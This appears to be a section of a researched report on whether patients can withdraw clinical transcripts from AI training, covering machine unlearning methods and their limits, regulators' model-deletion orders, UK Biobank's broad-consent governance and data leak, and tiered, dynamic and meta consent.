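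If the training itself was unlawful, authorities can fine the developer, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If the developer can't separate that part, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, if that is proportionate. They may consider the risk to patients, the amount of data, the cost, and whether the developer could retrain the model instead. An authority seems unlikely to make a company destroy a widely used model over one transcript among thousands.

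### Retraining the model, or part of it

Developers can't simply subtract a patient's transcript from a trained model. Training software processes small batches of examples in random order and adjusts the model's parameters after each batch. Each adjustment builds on the earlier ones, so the transcript also affects what the model learns from later patients. The software normally keeps no record of how much the transcript changed the parameters.

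Researchers use the term "machine unlearning" for methods that remove the influence of particular training data, but they also use it more widely. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) reserves "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, as opposed to a whole subject or ability. A patient with diabetes who withdraws consent wants untraining, because she has no reason to want the model to lose what it learned about diabetes from everyone else.

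Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, set a strict standard for unlearning a patient's data. Training involves chance, so the same procedure and dataset can produce many different models, some more probable than others. The developer has unlearned the patient's data if its unlearning procedure produces each possible model with the same probability as the original training procedure would have without that data.

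Retraining from scratch without her data meets this standard by definition, but it means paying for the whole training run again. Inspecting the finished model also can't prove that the developer left her data out, because different datasets can produce the same parameters, and parameters can vary between runs on the same dataset. She therefore has to trust the developer's account of how it retrained the model.

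Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to meet the same standard, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer has to set it up before anyone withdraws:

1. It divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and puts each patient's data in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
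3. Within a shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. To get an answer, it combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.
5. When a patient withdraws, it goes back to the copy saved before her slice and retrains that one model from there without her.

With 20 equal shards, one withdrawal means retraining at most 5% of the system, but the saving shrinks quickly as withdrawals accumulate. Suppose the developer handles 20 requests together, from patients spread at random across the shards. The probability that a given shard is unaffected is 0.95 for one request and 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, for all 20. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8, or 64% of the system. With 60 requests, or three per shard, the expected share is about 95%. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves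 time only while there are fewer than three requests per shard.

Sharding can also make the system less accurate, because each model learns from a fraction of the data. In the paper's tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on simple tasks, and retraining was 4.6 times faster for eight requests on a set of shopping records. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, retraining for 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by about 19 points. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points. In medicine, the loss of accuracy could mainly affect people with rare diseases. If a dataset has 40 patients with a condition, each of the 20 models would train on about two of them. A scribe built this way would also have to run 20 language models to draft one note.

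*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) proposes another design that allows for deletion, in which the model's memory has a separate key for each training example and the developer removes an example by deleting its key. The paper mentions patients who withdraw from clinical studies as a reason to plan for deletion. The design could suit a hospital that is about to commission a model, but it doesn't help patients whose data are already in a conventional one.

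### Approximate methods and how they perform

For existing large models, researchers mostly study approximate unlearning, which adjusts the trained model until it behaves roughly as if it had never seen the withdrawn records. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the model's parameters to increase its error on those records. Used alone, it tends to ruin the model. When Sharma and colleagues used it to remove 128 records, the better of their two models fell from 0.60 to 0.06 on a measure of diagnostic accuracy where 1 is perfect.

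Most methods therefore also protect what the model learned from everyone else. One, GradDiff, minimises −*L*(withdrawn) + *L*(retained), where *L* is the model's error on each group of records. Another, RMU, scrambles the internal signals that the withdrawn records produce and tries to leave the signals from other records unchanged.

To check whether withdrawn records still influence a model, researchers can compare it with one retrained from scratch without them, test whether an attacker can still tell that they were in the training data, or try to extract their content. Passing the second test means little if the attack also failed before the records were removed. Sharma and colleagues' most successful method, SCRUB, left the better model about as accurate as a retrained one and lowered the attack score from 0.04 to 0.01, but the attack could detect almost nothing even before SCRUB was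 applied.

Language models that can answer questions about individual patients are a harder case. In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) trained the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 8,820 de-identified patient notes from published medical reports and on questions about those notes. They then used four methods to remove information about a randomly chosen 5% to 25% of the patients from the model.

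None of the methods worked reliably. RMU and SimNPO kept the model useful but removed very little, scoring below 0.15 on a scale where 1 is complete removal. KL-Min scored above 0.9, but only because the model produced repeated, meaningless tokens, which made it useless for the remaining patients too. GradDiff seemed to do better with the smaller groups, but with 5% of patients removed, its answers still contained about as many disease-related terms from those patients' notes as the answers from RMU and SimNPO. With 20% removed, the model collapsed.

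New questions also brought out information from notes that the methods had supposedly removed. Davoudi and colleagues warn that using these methods to answer deletion requests would create "a false sense of privacy compliance".

When all the removed patients had cancer, the model also got worse at answering questions about the cancer patients who remained. Its score for them fell from about 0.83 with 441 patients removed to about 0.37 with 2,205 removed, while its score for patients with other diseases stayed at 0.90 or above. Those 2,205 patients were 83% of all the cancer patients in the dataset, so ordinary withdrawals would do much less harm. Still, a model retrained from scratch would have kept the remaining patients' notes, so much of the damage came from the removal method. The smallest group in any of these tests was 441 people, so the tests don't show how well the methods would remove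 a single patient.

Other evaluations of large models are similarly discouraging. Pan and Wang (2026) found in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* that a conversation could often recover knowledge that seemed gone when they asked single questions. Stronger unlearning held up better, but often by making the model's behaviour rigid instead of erasing the knowledge. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) surveyed research up to August 2026 in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They describe recoveries through new prompts, repeated sampling and even compressing the model to save memory, but add that some recovery tests give false alarms, so an apparent leak does not always mean that removal failed.

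Unlearning can create its own privacy risk. According to Xu and colleagues, someone with copies of the model from before and after an update may be able to compare them and work out what the developer removed. A patient who withdrew to protect her privacy could therefore draw attention to her record. Changing the model's parameters also doesn't remove copies of her data elsewhere in the product. If a scribe looks up earlier notes in a search index, the developer has to delete her notes from the index as well.

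### Models that other firms have built

By the time a patient withdraws consent, other companies may have built on a model trained on her transcript. A hospital group might have fine-tuned it, or trained it further on the group's own data. Another firm might have distilled it, training a smaller model to imitate its answers. If the original developer retrains its model without her transcript, the models already derived from it do not change.

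Fine-tuning does not reliably overwrite what the first model memorised. Li and colleagues looked for passages that a medical model had memorised from clinical guidelines, then trained it further on exam questions and looked again. Depending on prompt length, between 62% and 87% of all the memorised passages they found appeared both before and after the further training. They tested guidelines, not patient records, but the result gives little reason to expect that a customer's fine-tuning would remove a patient's words. A distilled model learns from the first model's answers and may never receive the transcript, so whether it learns anything about the patient depends on what those answers contained.

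A firm with a descendant model usually doesn't have the original training data. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that this can make exact removal impossible, even if the patient gives the firm the record to be removed. Suppose, for example, that two hospitals each flag any patient whose blood pressure is at least as high as the lowest reading among their known cases. One hospital has cases at 140, 150 and 160, and the other at 140, 170 and 180. Both models consist of the single number 140. If the patient with the reading of 140 withdraws, the threshold should become 150 at the first hospital or 170 at the second, but a firm that has only the number 140 can't tell which applies.

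A developer could pass on enough extra information for its customers to remove patients' data from the model themselves. Radić and colleagues show that, for simple threshold models like this one, the information needed to handle any possible deletion request can amount to the entire dataset. In that case, the customers would hold far more patient data than before.

It is more realistic for the original developer to retrain its model and for each customer to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version. Fine-tuning usually costs much less than the original training, but the developer has to tell every customer, and each has to agree to do it. In the EU, the EDPB suggests that a developer that erases unlawfully processed data may have to notify the companies using its model. Those companies should also have checked that the developer did not train the model unlawfully, at least if it still contains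 personal data. Neither duty gives the patient a way to find the fine-tuned models herself.

### Orders to destroy models

American regulators have occasionally made companies delete entire models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, did this in 2021 with the photo storage app Everalbum. It alleged that the company had misled customers about its use of facial recognition and had kept photos from closed accounts after promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures.

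In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data that its app for children had collected without parents' permission. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over facial recognition in its shops, required the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

An FTC order to delete a model denies a company the product it gained by breaking the rules, which a fine may not do. But such an order depends on the company having done something unfair or deceptive. A vendor that trained on de-identified transcripts, as HIPAA and its contract allowed, would not normally face such an order just because a patient later changed her mind. The FTC also has little power over non-profit organisations, which include many American hospitals, although it can act against their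 commercial vendors. Patients can't sue under the FTC Act themselves. Deleting a model that clinics rely on would also take the tool away from their patients.

### Whether stopping future training is enough

Since removal is so difficult, a developer could promise only to exclude withdrawn data from the training of new models. O'Dea, Naz and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Building the foundations for global data banking in digital phenotyping* for a databank of phone and wearable data from young people with depression. Existing models and completed analyses would stay as they are. For each model, researchers would record the datasets used to train it, the dates, and what participants had consented to.

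Good arguments support this kind of prospective withdrawal. It follows the legal rule that withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, and it resembles ordinary research, where participants who leave a study can't take back its published results. Patients who know the limit beforehand can refuse to take part. A modest promise that the developer keeps is also better for patients than a promise of complete removal that relies on methods like those in *AMNESIA*.

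Letting patients withdraw their records only from future training is not enough if the existing model can reproduce those records, because the patients remain exposed for as long as anyone uses it. A developer that offers only this kind of withdrawal should therefore test a model for memorisation before releasing it, and take it out of use if it later fails such a test.

The promise also depends on what counts as a new model. A company could keep fine-tuning the same model for ten years and never have to leave out the data of patients who withdrew consent. It could avoid this by retraining from scratch once a year, using only the data of patients who still consent, and retiring the old version. A withdrawal would then take effect in the company's own products within about a year, without a separate retraining run for each patient. Customers with fine-tuned versions would have to agree to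 retire them on the same date.

A delay before training would also help. The EDPB lists a reasonable gap between collecting data and using it among the safeguards developers can offer. If a vendor waited 90 days, a patient who changed her mind within that time could have her transcript removed before the vendor trained any model on it.

With these terms, a patient who agreed to training would know what withdrawing her consent would cover, and the company could keep its promises. The patient in the example never agreed to training, so if a vendor trained on her transcript anyway, promising to leave it out of the next model's training data would not make up for ignoring her refusal.

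## Broad consent as agreement to a system of governance

Biobanks cannot list all their future studies, just as a scribe vendor cannot list all its future products, so many ask for broad consent. The donor agrees once to a wide range of later research within stated limits, and lets the biobank decide which studies fall within those limits.

### How it works in a biobank

UK Biobank is a charity that holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. The volunteers visited an assessment centre, answered questions, gave blood and urine samples, and signed a form allowing long-term use of their samples and health records for "health-related research purposes". UK Biobank told them in a leaflet that approved researchers might work abroad or for companies, but it could not name the studies.

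UK Biobank decides on each application for data as it arrives, following a procedure described in a report by its Oversight Committee (UK Biobank, 2026). Staff check that the applicants belong to an institution with a record of health research, and ethicists from Oxford University review the applications. The project must be health-related and in the public interest. Applications that raise concerns go to an Access Committee, which can consult an ethics committee and a panel of participants. The institution then signs a contract that forbids it to pass on the data or use them for anything else, and it must report every year and publish its findings. UK Biobank lists approved projects on its website but does not ask individual participants about any of them.

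Blanket consent sets no limits on later use. In *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025) explain that broad consent typically rules out some research, such as commercial or genetic studies, and adds safeguards such as ethics review and a right to withdraw. The wording of a form doesn't always show which kind of consent it is, because a phrase like "any health research" hardly limits use unless a committee reviews applications and turns some down.

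Three sets of rules support broad consent. One is the World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, a non-binding ethical code for health databases and biobanks. Under its 2016 version, consent to storage for many indefinite uses is valid only if people have been told, among other things, the collection's purpose, how it is governed, the rules for access and whether companies may profit. An ethics committee must also check whether the original consent is sufficient for each planned use.

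Recital 33 of the GDPR allows people to consent to areas of research, but only when researchers follow recognised ethical standards. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but is not binding by itself.

In the United States, the Common Rule, which governs federally supported research on people, has allowed broad consent for secondary research with identifiable data and samples since its 2018 revision. The form must describe the types of research, the kinds of institution that might receive the data, and how long those institutions may use the data, even if the period is indefinite. Unless the researchers plan to tell people about individual studies, the form must also warn people that they won't be told and that they might have refused some of the studies. If someone refuses broad consent, an ethics board may not later waive consent for the same identifiable data. But researchers can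 avoid these requirements by removing the identifiers, because the Common Rule no longer applies.

### The case for authorising a decision-maker

The main defence of broad consent is that people can make an informed choice about who will decide for them. Someone who sets up a monthly donation to a cancer charity does not pick the research grants. She still gives knowingly if she has found out what the charity funds, who chooses the projects and how to cancel. She can learn all of this when she signs up, even though nobody can yet tell her which grants the charity will award in ten years. The argument only works if the charity keeps to its purpose and she could tell if it did not.

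Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *Broad consent for biobanks is best* by considering the risks to donors. In a drug trial, the main dangers come from that trial's procedures, so it makes sense to explain them before each trial. Once a biobank has a donor's blood sample, almost no physical risk remains. Her information could still leak, but the likelihood depends mostly on the biobank's security, policies and contracts, which are much the same for every study. She could therefore learn more about her risks from one thorough conversation about how the biobank operates than from many short requests about individual studies.

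Mikkelsen and colleagues also ask whether a form of consent lets donors judge if the research fits their values, and whether it protects them for as long as the biobank keeps their data. Ordinary broad consent does poorly on both. A donor can't compare her values with studies she never hears about, and after 15 years she may have forgotten that the biobank has her data.

Their solution is to make broad consent "deep" by adding two duties. The biobank or an ethics board must check separately whether each study falls within what donors agreed to. To make this check meaningful, the consent form must state the biobank's core values and any research it excludes. The biobank must also write to all living, competent donors regularly, for example once a year, about recent results and newly approved studies. The form would make consent conditional on these messages, so a biobank that stopped sending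 them would lose its permission without any donor having to act.

Mikkelsen and colleagues accept that deep consent has drawbacks. A clearly defined scope will block some research that donors would have allowed, and some donors will still end up in studies they would have refused. They consider deep consent the least bad option and doubt that models offering donors more choices, such as tiered or dynamic consent, would do better.

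### Why critics say it is not informed

Critics answer that a donor can know who will decide on future studies without knowing what she has agreed to. She may be satisfied that a biobank has excellent security and a careful committee and still not know whether it will one day approve a study she would find repugnant, such as one on the genetics of intelligence.

The argument from risk does not adequately answer a participant who objects to a study's purpose. The chance of a leak depends mainly on the biobank, but the purpose varies from study to study. A list of excluded research covers only the uses its writers foresaw. In *The research relationship*, Thompson, Lyle and colleagues use a UK Biobank case to show that trying to fit new research to old consent risks overlooking important ethical issues. It seems fair to say that broad consent can be informed consent to delegating decisions,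 but not to each use the delegate later permits.

Consent to the use of future health records raises another problem, because the records change as well as the research. A healthy man of 30 might let a biobank follow his medical records without much thought because they list only a broken wrist and some vaccinations. By 50, they may also include a stay in a psychiatric ward and treatment for a drug problem. In the United States, his permission could still apply, because HIPAA allows an authorization for a research database to state that it has no expiry date. UK Biobank's consent form covers use "even after my incapacity or death".

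He has a right to withdraw, but he must take the initiative, and few people in his position will remember having signed. Regular reminders would help. A stronger remedy would be to let access to new records lapse after a set period, such as five years, unless the donor renews it. Researchers would keep the samples and data they already had, so they would lose only the later records of people who refused or could not be found. That could still be a serious loss for a study of how diseases develop over decades.

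### What patients accept and what they criticise

When hospitals take care in asking for broad consent, most patients seem to give it. In *High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use*, Richter, Becker and colleagues (2026) offered a broad consent form to 390 consecutive rheumatology outpatients at a German university hospital between July 2023 and May 2024. The form was for a research platform that combines patient data from several sources and has a committee to oversee requests for the data. A team member explained the form in person for up to 15 minutes and stayed available for questions.

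Of the 390 patients, 292 (74.9%) signed, and one of them withdrew five months later. The form had eight items that patients could accept or refuse separately. Of the remaining 291 patients, 228 accepted all eight (78.4%, or 58% of everyone who received the form). Nobody refused the item that let universities and companies use patients' data for research, though ten people left it blank. Twenty refused to let the hospital tell their other doctors that they were taking part.

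These patients were making real decisions, so their choices are better evidence than answers to a hypothetical survey. There is still some doubt about how well they understood the form, as fewer than 1% asked about its content or technical details. The form also combined public and commercial research in one item, so patients could not agree to one and refuse the other. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the form does not discuss AI in depth, and that patients at a specialist centre may be unusually willing to consent. Few clinics could spare 15 minutes per patient for the consent process.

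Van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues heard much more criticism in telephone interviews of about an hour with 22 people from German patient organisations. Thirteen were ordinary members and nine were representatives, and most of the organisations dealt with rare or chronic diseases. Twelve of the 22 favoured broad consent, often because they wanted to give something back or hoped for better treatments. But many of these supporters also objected to its central features, namely its long duration and lack of a definite research aim. A majority did not want to agree without knowing what the data were for. One representative feared that AI might be able to undo the anonymisation in five years, and suggested renewing consent every five years.

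The interviewees may have been reacting to something closer to blanket consent. The interviewers told them that broad consent meant agreeing to many future projects "the content of which cannot yet be foreseen", a definition that included no limits, committee or right to withdraw. The sample was also small and unusually knowledgeable, so it can't show how common these objections are.

The two studies therefore disagree less than they first appear to. The Düsseldorf form already asked patients to renew their consent for new data after five years, much as the representative wanted, and patients who were critical in the interviews mostly wanted their data to be used. Van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues propose broad consent with regular news about studies and a way to leave any of them, which goes only one step beyond what Mikkelsen and colleagues recommend.

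### UK Biobank and the terms of its consent

Even a biobank with committees, contracts and a public register can lose its donors' agreement. In *Consent and its discontents*, the philosopher Barn (2025) argues that UK Biobank has allowed uses that break the terms on which people joined.

Part of the argument is that participants never properly understood those terms. The leaflet described the companies that might get access as "looking for new treatments". Consent is always to some description of what will happen, Barn reasons, so agreeing to a search for treatments does not mean agreeing to an insurer's risk analysis. Yet insurance companies have used the data to train algorithms that predict risk. 23andMe, which sold ancestry and health tests to consumers, also accessed the data twice in 2022, before it went bankrupt.

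Barn also doubts that insurers' research fits the biobank's purpose. Insurers that become better at predicting disease from genes could charge high-risk people more or refuse to cover them, which would hardly promote "health throughout society", in the words of the consent form.

The Guardian's *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms* reports that UK Biobank's website promised until February 2006 that insurers would not get even anonymised data. The biobank replied that this pledge came before recruitment formally began, and that volunteers received revised information when they enrolled. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank responds to claim it shared data with insurance companies* quotes the biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, as saying that all participants had agreed to health-related research by approved researchers from "all types of academic and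 commercial organisations". The biobank also argued that assessing disease risk more accurately is health research in the public interest.

UK Biobank has a reasonable case based on the wording of the consent form. That case is weaker as a defence of broad consent, because donors who can't know the future studies have to judge the biobank by its examples and promises, and both suggested that insurers would not be involved. UK Biobank seems to have reconsidered, as its website now says that it "used to" treat insurers' researchers like other applicants.

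Other uses became controversial only after approval. One researcher got access in 2015 to study the genetics of traits including height and cognitive ability, and later co-founded a company that screens embryos for couples having IVF. That company now screens only for disease risk. Another firm, Heliospect Genomics, got access in 2023. Undercover journalists found that it claimed to help parents choose embryos by predicted intelligence, with a possible gain of more than six IQ points. Few people who gave blood for research into illness would probably have expected to contribute to selecting embryos for intelligence.

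Barn admits that such uses are hard to foresee at approval, and that stricter ethics review might not catch them. Anyone can build on published science, and participants in an ordinary drug trial have no veto over what others do with its results either. But a committee has some warning when an application names cognitive ability. UK Biobank does recognise limits of this kind. It denied reports that a "race science" group had obtained its data, and said that findings "should not cause harm" and that it does not allow such research.

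UK Biobank has changed its system of governance since donors agreed to it, replacing the independent council that oversaw its ethical framework with an advisory committee of its own board. If donors consent to a way of making decisions rather than to particular studies, a change like this alters what they consented to, and they should arguably be told about it, as they would be about a new purpose for their data.

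### What happened when data left the biobank

In April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its de-identified data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. The biobank found three listings, one of which described records on all 500,000 participants. In two cases, the hospitals said that a person not registered on the project had used a colleague's account. Rules forbade researchers to download participants' records, but researchers could export their results, and nobody checked whether the exported files contained records. UK Biobank believes that none of the listed data were sold. It closed its research platform and banned the institutions involved.

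The Oversight Committee also found that about 700 institutions had not confirmed that downloaded data had been deleted. Until 2024, researchers could download data to their own computers if they promised to delete it when the project ended.

UK Biobank says it knows of no participant who has been re-identified without their cooperation. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute is less reassured, saying in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that the data had leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year and that two facts about a person can be enough to find them in a leaked file. According to Caixin's Chinese news report *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (November 2026), UK Biobank is reopening in stages and will vet researchers and institutions more strictly. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, draws the lesson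 that review before access is not enough and that a biobank has to keep overseeing what users do with the data.

The incident also tested how participants respond to a reminder, because UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 of them. By 22 May, 276 people (fewer than one in 1,500) had asked to withdraw, and 158 had confirmed their withdrawal. Most participants may well still trust the biobank. Others perhaps did not read the message, or saw little point in withdrawing, since it would not bring back copies of the data that had already left the biobank. The biobank could not reach about 9,000 participants because it had no valid address for them.

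### A biobank's safeguards in a vendor chain

A hospital could easily copy the wording of broad consent and ask patients to let an AI scribe vendor use their transcripts "to improve health care", but it would be harder to copy the institutions that broad consent relies on.

| Part of the system | UK Biobank | A hospital that buys an AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
| A single custodian | Controls access and can cut off a user | The hospital and vendor each hold data, and the vendor's suppliers may too |
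| Approval of each new use | Staff and an Access Committee, with ethics advice | Often nobody, once the hospital has signed the contract |
| A public-interest purpose | Health-related research | Whatever product development the contract allows |
| A register of uses | A public list of approved projects | At most a list of suppliers, without the products they helped to build |
| News for participants | A website, and letters or emails to most of them | Usually none about later uses |

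Without these parts, the patient would be authorising the vendor to judge for itself whether its own next product was a proper use of her words. The vendor would have a financial interest in saying yes and no duty to tell her what it had decided. Biobanks are not neutral either, since they want researchers to use their data, but UK Biobank does not own the products that its users develop. Letting the vendor decide in this way is close to blanket consent, even if the form calls it broad consent.

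Broad consent would still have some value in this setting. A patient who dislikes the whole idea could refuse, if the hospital had a way to exclude her data. Patients who agreed would have given fair permission for uses that anyone would expect, such as correcting the scribe's mistakes with drug names. But the vendor could learn very little from their consent about whether they accept a tool for insurers.

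A vendor contract can ban the sale of data or restrict training, so supporters of vendors could argue that it can take the committee's place. A strict contract may protect patients better than a lax committee, but patients have no say in its terms. Under Abridge's government template, for example, one official can lift the ban on training. Patients can't be said to have approved a system of governance that they have never seen and that others can change without telling them.

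Patients are also in a different position from biobank volunteers. UK Biobank's participants accepted an invitation and travelled to an assessment centre to contribute to research. A patient with chest pain has come for help, and she is asked for consent while dealing with everything else that day.

A hospital could build the missing parts itself. It would keep the transcripts under its own control, and a vendor that wanted them for anything beyond writing notes would have to apply to a committee that included patients. The hospital would publish each decision and send patients a yearly summary through its portal. It could then ask for broad consent in terms that describe something real:

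> A committee of patients, doctors and ethicists may let companies use your transcript, with your name removed, to improve tools for writing medical notes. It will not approve uses for insurance or advertising. We publish every decision, and you can withdraw from future uses at any time.

This would be expensive. UK Biobank estimates that checking every outgoing file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. A hospital would have far fewer files to check, but also far less money. A vendor with hundreds of customers might face hundreds of committees that gave different answers, and would probably take its training data from hospitals that asked fewer questions. Hospitals could share one committee, which would spread the cost and make it harder for a vendor to go elsewhere.

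As well as overseeing access to the transcripts, the committee would need to approve the release of each model trained on them and set binding limits on the model's later uses. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce that data. Even a model that reveals nothing can end up in a product that patients would reject, as happened with the embryo screening companies. If the vendor may take the trained model and sell it for any purpose, the hospital can lose control over how the model is used even if every transcript stays on the hospital's own servers.

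## Tiered, dynamic and meta consent

Under broad consent, a patient agrees once and someone else decides on each later use of the data. Tiered, dynamic and meta consent leave more of those decisions to the patient. Researchers developed these models mainly for biobanks and health databases, and a few systems have now run long enough to show how people use the extra choices.

### How the models work

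Tiered consent replaces one question with several. A patient might allow research on heart disease but not on genetics, or research by universities but not by companies. She normally answers once, unless she ticks an option such as "contact me about each study". Skipping a question means no on an opt-in form and yes on an opt-out form, where every box starts ticked. Whoever releases the data then has to check her answers and exclude her data from the uses she refused.

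Dynamic consent moves these choices to a website or app. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) describes an interface developed with three Oxford biobanks. Participants can agree to a broad range of uses, choose to be asked before each study, or set different rules for different kinds of research. They can change their minds at any time and choose how often the biobank contacts them. For each new study, the software finds people willing to take part. The biobank decides which options to offer and whether they start as opt-in or opt-out. Because the same platform can handle broad, tiered or study-by-study consent, Wiertz and Boldt consider dynamic consent a tool for obtaining consent rather than a separate model.

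Meta consent lets patients choose how they will be asked for consent in future. Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, offer four settings: ask me about every project, ask me only about broad categories of research, always allow, and never allow. A patient picks one for each type of data and each type of research. She might always allow public research, for example, but want a request before every commercial project. She can change the settings at any time and should get regular reminders to review them. Someone has to run a system that stores the settings, sends the requests and passes the answers to researchers.

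Such a system needs a rule for people who never open the app, and for those who ask to decide case by case and then don't reply. If the system treats silence as refusal, researchers lose the data of everyone who was too busy to answer. Treating silence as consent reduces the request to a notice that the data will be used unless the patient objects.

### A menu for the AI scribe

The patient in the example could refuse only one thing on her form, the training of commercial models. A fuller menu might separate five uses of her recording:

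| Use | Her options | If she leaves it blank | Who must act if she says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing her note | Yes / no / ask me at each visit | The doctor types the note | The hospital |
| Checking the scribe's accuracy | Yes / no | No | The hospital, if its own staff do the checks; otherwise the vendor and its annotators |
| Training a model for this hospital only | Yes / no / ask me each time | No | The hospital, if it trains the model itself; otherwise the vendor too |
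| Developing the vendor's products | Yes / no / ask me each time | No | The vendor and anyone who prepares its training data |
| Passing data to other companies, except those needed to write the note | Yes / no / ask me each time | No | The vendor and every company that already has a copy |

If the menu offered only "yes" and "no", it would be tiered consent. The "ask me" option adds an element of meta consent. The hospital could make the menu dynamic by putting it in its patient portal, where the patient can change her answers.

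The hospital can honour her choice about the note by itself. It can also honour her choices about the checks and its own model if it keeps that work in-house. Honouring a refusal of product development or transfers depends on whether the vendor can exclude one patient's data, as it did for the refusal on her original form. Transfers also involve companies that may have no contract with the hospital.

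"Ask me each time" is harder still to carry out down the chain. The vendor normally can't contact patients, so it would have to tell the hospital about each new product before starting to train it. The owner of a de-identified dataset can't send a patient a request if it doesn't know who she is, so the vendor has to apply her choices before de-identifying her data. If the vendor can't exclude individual patients, the hospital should not offer them a choice about product development. It should either tell patients that they have no choice about this use or forbid it for everyone.

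### What people choose

Many people distinguish between recipients when a consent form lets them. In *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019) gave tiered forms to 1,246 patients at two medical centres in California. The centres followed the patients' choices during the study. Only 3.7% refused to share with researchers at their own institution, but 28.3% refused non-profit institutions and 47.4% refused companies. Almost three quarters (72.9%) were willing to share some of their data but not all of it with everyone. A single yes-or-no question would have made these patients share either more or less than they wanted.

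Ploug and Holm found a similar pattern when they tested their app in Denmark. Of the 221 people who completed it, 62.0% wanted to be asked before every private commercial project, compared with 29.9% for public research. Only 4.1% ruled out commercial research altogether. This suggests that many people with reservations about companies might agree once they know what the company wants to do.

A much larger Australian project tested couples for their chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition. In *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026) report that 4,288 participants answered detailed questions about later uses of their data. About 78% allowed universities to use the data, 59.2% allowed governments and 33.7% allowed companies.

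Those 4,288 people were only 23.5% of the 18,212 participants. The others gave broad consent on a different page, and most never opened the detailed questions, which were an optional item on a dashboard. Another 86 people, most of whom had run into technical problems, used a version that showed the questions during enrolment, and 87.2% of them answered. This group was small and unusual, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many people skipped the questions because they didn't notice them.

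If the broad consent of the other 13,924 people covered companies, and if they felt the same way as those who answered, about 9,200 of them gave a permission they would not have given if asked directly. The true number may be lower, since people with strong views were probably more likely to look for the menu.

### How well people understand the choices

More than three quarters of the Danish users rated the choices easy to understand, but Ploug and Holm did not test whether the users had understood them. Half of the users spent 32 seconds or less on the page that explained the four types of consent. That may be enough time to grasp the difference between "always ask" and "never ask", but it is hardly enough to think through what a commercial project might involve.

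In *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*, Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026) tested two consent designs with seven heart patients aged 55 to 74. One showed all the recipients and purposes on a single screen, while the other used several screens and let patients choose which recipient got which data. The researchers found no significant difference in workload, ease of use, sense of control or willingness to share, but with only seven participants they could have detected only a very large difference.

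In the interviews, most patients preferred the version with several screens but also wanted the process to take little effort, which Pakianathan and colleagues call the "control-burden paradox". They were happy to make a quick choice about sharing data with doctors and researchers, whom they trusted, but wanted finer control over sharing with insurers and policymakers. They were also unsure how AI systems would use their data. One felt "powerless" about it, and several wanted a clear statement about AI at the start of the consent process. For an AI scribe, these findings support a short consent menu with more detail on commercial uses than on the note itself.

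Many people also give up partway through. In California, 336 of the 1,582 patients who agreed to join the study (21%) never completed their choices, despite being offered a $10 gift card for finishing. In Denmark, 84 of the 305 people who opened the link to the app (28%) did not finish. Hospital patients would leave menus unfinished too, so the "if she leaves it blank" column would apply to a good share of their data.

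### How often people change their minds

The longest experience with dynamic consent comes from CHRIS, a health study in the Italian Alps that has used it since 2011. Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues report in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (2022) that only 22 of 13,393 participants changed any choice between 2011 and 2018. The most common change, made 14 times, concerned whether participants wanted to hear about findings relevant to their health. Nine changes concerned data sharing, which more than 98% of participants had accepted.

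Participants were even less active in an earlier trial by the Australian team, described in *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023). The researchers invited people with inherited heart conditions to register for a dynamic consent website. Registration was 15.5% among those invited in person and 11.8% among those invited later by email. Most logged in once, and nobody changed a choice. When the researchers began sharing data, they notified 50 participants who had asked to hear about it, but none logged back in.

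Supporters can say that people who chose carefully have no reason to change their settings and that a notice can reassure someone who does nothing in response, while critics can say that most people forget the website exists. The genetic screening project gives some support to both. Of the participants who had made choices on its website, 6.7% later changed them, but 60.6% of the changes came within an hour of the first answer, when these people were probably still filling in the page. Later changes clustered around events. In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people made 202 changes, and another 43 made 219 after an email warned them that the website would close. People seem to reconsider when prompted, so regular reminders are probably more useful than a settings page that few people visit.

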